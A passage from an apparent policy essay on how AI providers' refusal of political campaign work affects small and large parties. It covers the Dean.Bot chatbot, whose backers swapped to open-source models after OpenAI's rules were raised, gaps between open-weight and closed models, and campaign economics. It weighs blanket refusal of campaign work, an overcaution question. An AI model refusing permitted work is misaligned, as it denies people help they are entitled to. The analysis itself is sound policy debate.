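Some campaigns will also break the rules without knowing it. A third of the professionals in the same survey had no AI policy, and Harbath told Campaigns & Elections that small operations often lack policies of many kinds. This could help small parties, since a volunteer who has never read the usage policy won't be deterred by it. But small parties could also lose their accounts in the last week of the campaign, while a large party would have a lawyer to warn it in time.

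### Campaigns with engineers

Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips, shows how a group with money and technical contacts reacts to a ban. Two Silicon Valley entrepreneurs had set up the political committee behind it, and one of them had been chief of staff to OpenAI's Sam Altman. The investor Bill Ackman had given the committee $1 million, according to Rappler, and few small parties could get help from such people.

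According to Spectrum News (2024), which drew on The Washington Post's reporting, one of the founders told Delphi, the start-up that ran the bot, to replace ChatGPT with open-source technology after the newspaper asked about OpenAI's rules. The new version stayed online until OpenAI suspended Delphi's account. Delphi then switched the bot off and banned political organisations from its platform.

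The committee had found a substitute model within days, but it couldn't keep the bot running because it had hired a company that needed OpenAI for its other business. A campaign with its own engineers and computers wouldn't have had that problem.

The quality of such substitutes has become much less of an obstacle. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, with a score of 337. The closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

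A party that would rather not use a Chinese model has to wait longer. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged by about four months on average.

Neither index measures how well a model writes a leaflet in Estonian. But a party that used the best closed model in early September would have thought its leaflets good enough, and by December it could get similar general ability from a model that no company can withdraw. For campaigns able to run such a model, refusal does little to lower the quality of their leaflets and mainly adds the work of setting the model up.

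The largest open-weight models need expensive computers, so a small party can't run one on an office laptop. It could run a smaller, weaker model or pay a company that hosts large ones. If enough of these companies sell to campaigns, having engineers will matter less. Until then, refusal favours campaigns that employ engineers or have allies who do.

In America it's hard to say which party would gain if AI models refused every campaign. Schneier on Security reported in 2025 that Higher Ground Labs, a progressive investment fund, had put $50 million into campaign technology since 2017, while a Republican counterpart had announced a single investment of $50,000 since 2022. Yet 14% of Republican consultants and only 3% of Democratic ones told the American Association of Political Consultants that they used AI built for political work. Many of the start-ups that build these tools may rely on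 closed models, in which case a refusal would affect both them and their customers.

### What money can still buy

Supporters of blanket refusal reply that open access helps rich campaigns too. Suppose a leaflet takes £100 of staff time to write and AI cuts that to £10. A party with £1,000 for writing can then produce 100 leaflets instead of 10, and a party with £50,000 can produce 5,000 instead of 500. The rich party still produces 50 times as many, but its lead has grown from 490 leaflets to 4,900.

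How much that lead matters depends on the task. A party needs only a few good speeches, a clear manifesto and accurate briefings, and once it has them, more money adds little. The thousandth version of a leaflet is much less useful than the first, especially since tailoring adds so little to persuasion. For this kind of work, open access probably helps the poorer party catch up.

The reply is more convincing for messages that keep winning votes as a campaign pays for more of them. A chatbot can talk to as many voters as a party can attract to it, and a rich party can pay to attract more, buy bigger contact lists and employ more staff to check the output. AI makes these purchases more useful. For example, a list of two million addresses is worth more to a party that can write to all of them cheaply.

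OpenAI's narrower rule deals with part of this problem. A small party can get help with speeches and research, and a rich one can't use the same model to mass-email two million people. But the rich party can still hire people to write its mass emails, and a small party may have been relying on AI because it couldn't afford to hire anyone.

The rule also favours parties with many volunteers, since it allows phone scripts but not automated calls. If each volunteer makes 40 calls in an evening, a party with 300 volunteers can reach 12,000 homes, while a party with ten can reach 400 and can't use the model to automate calls to the rest.
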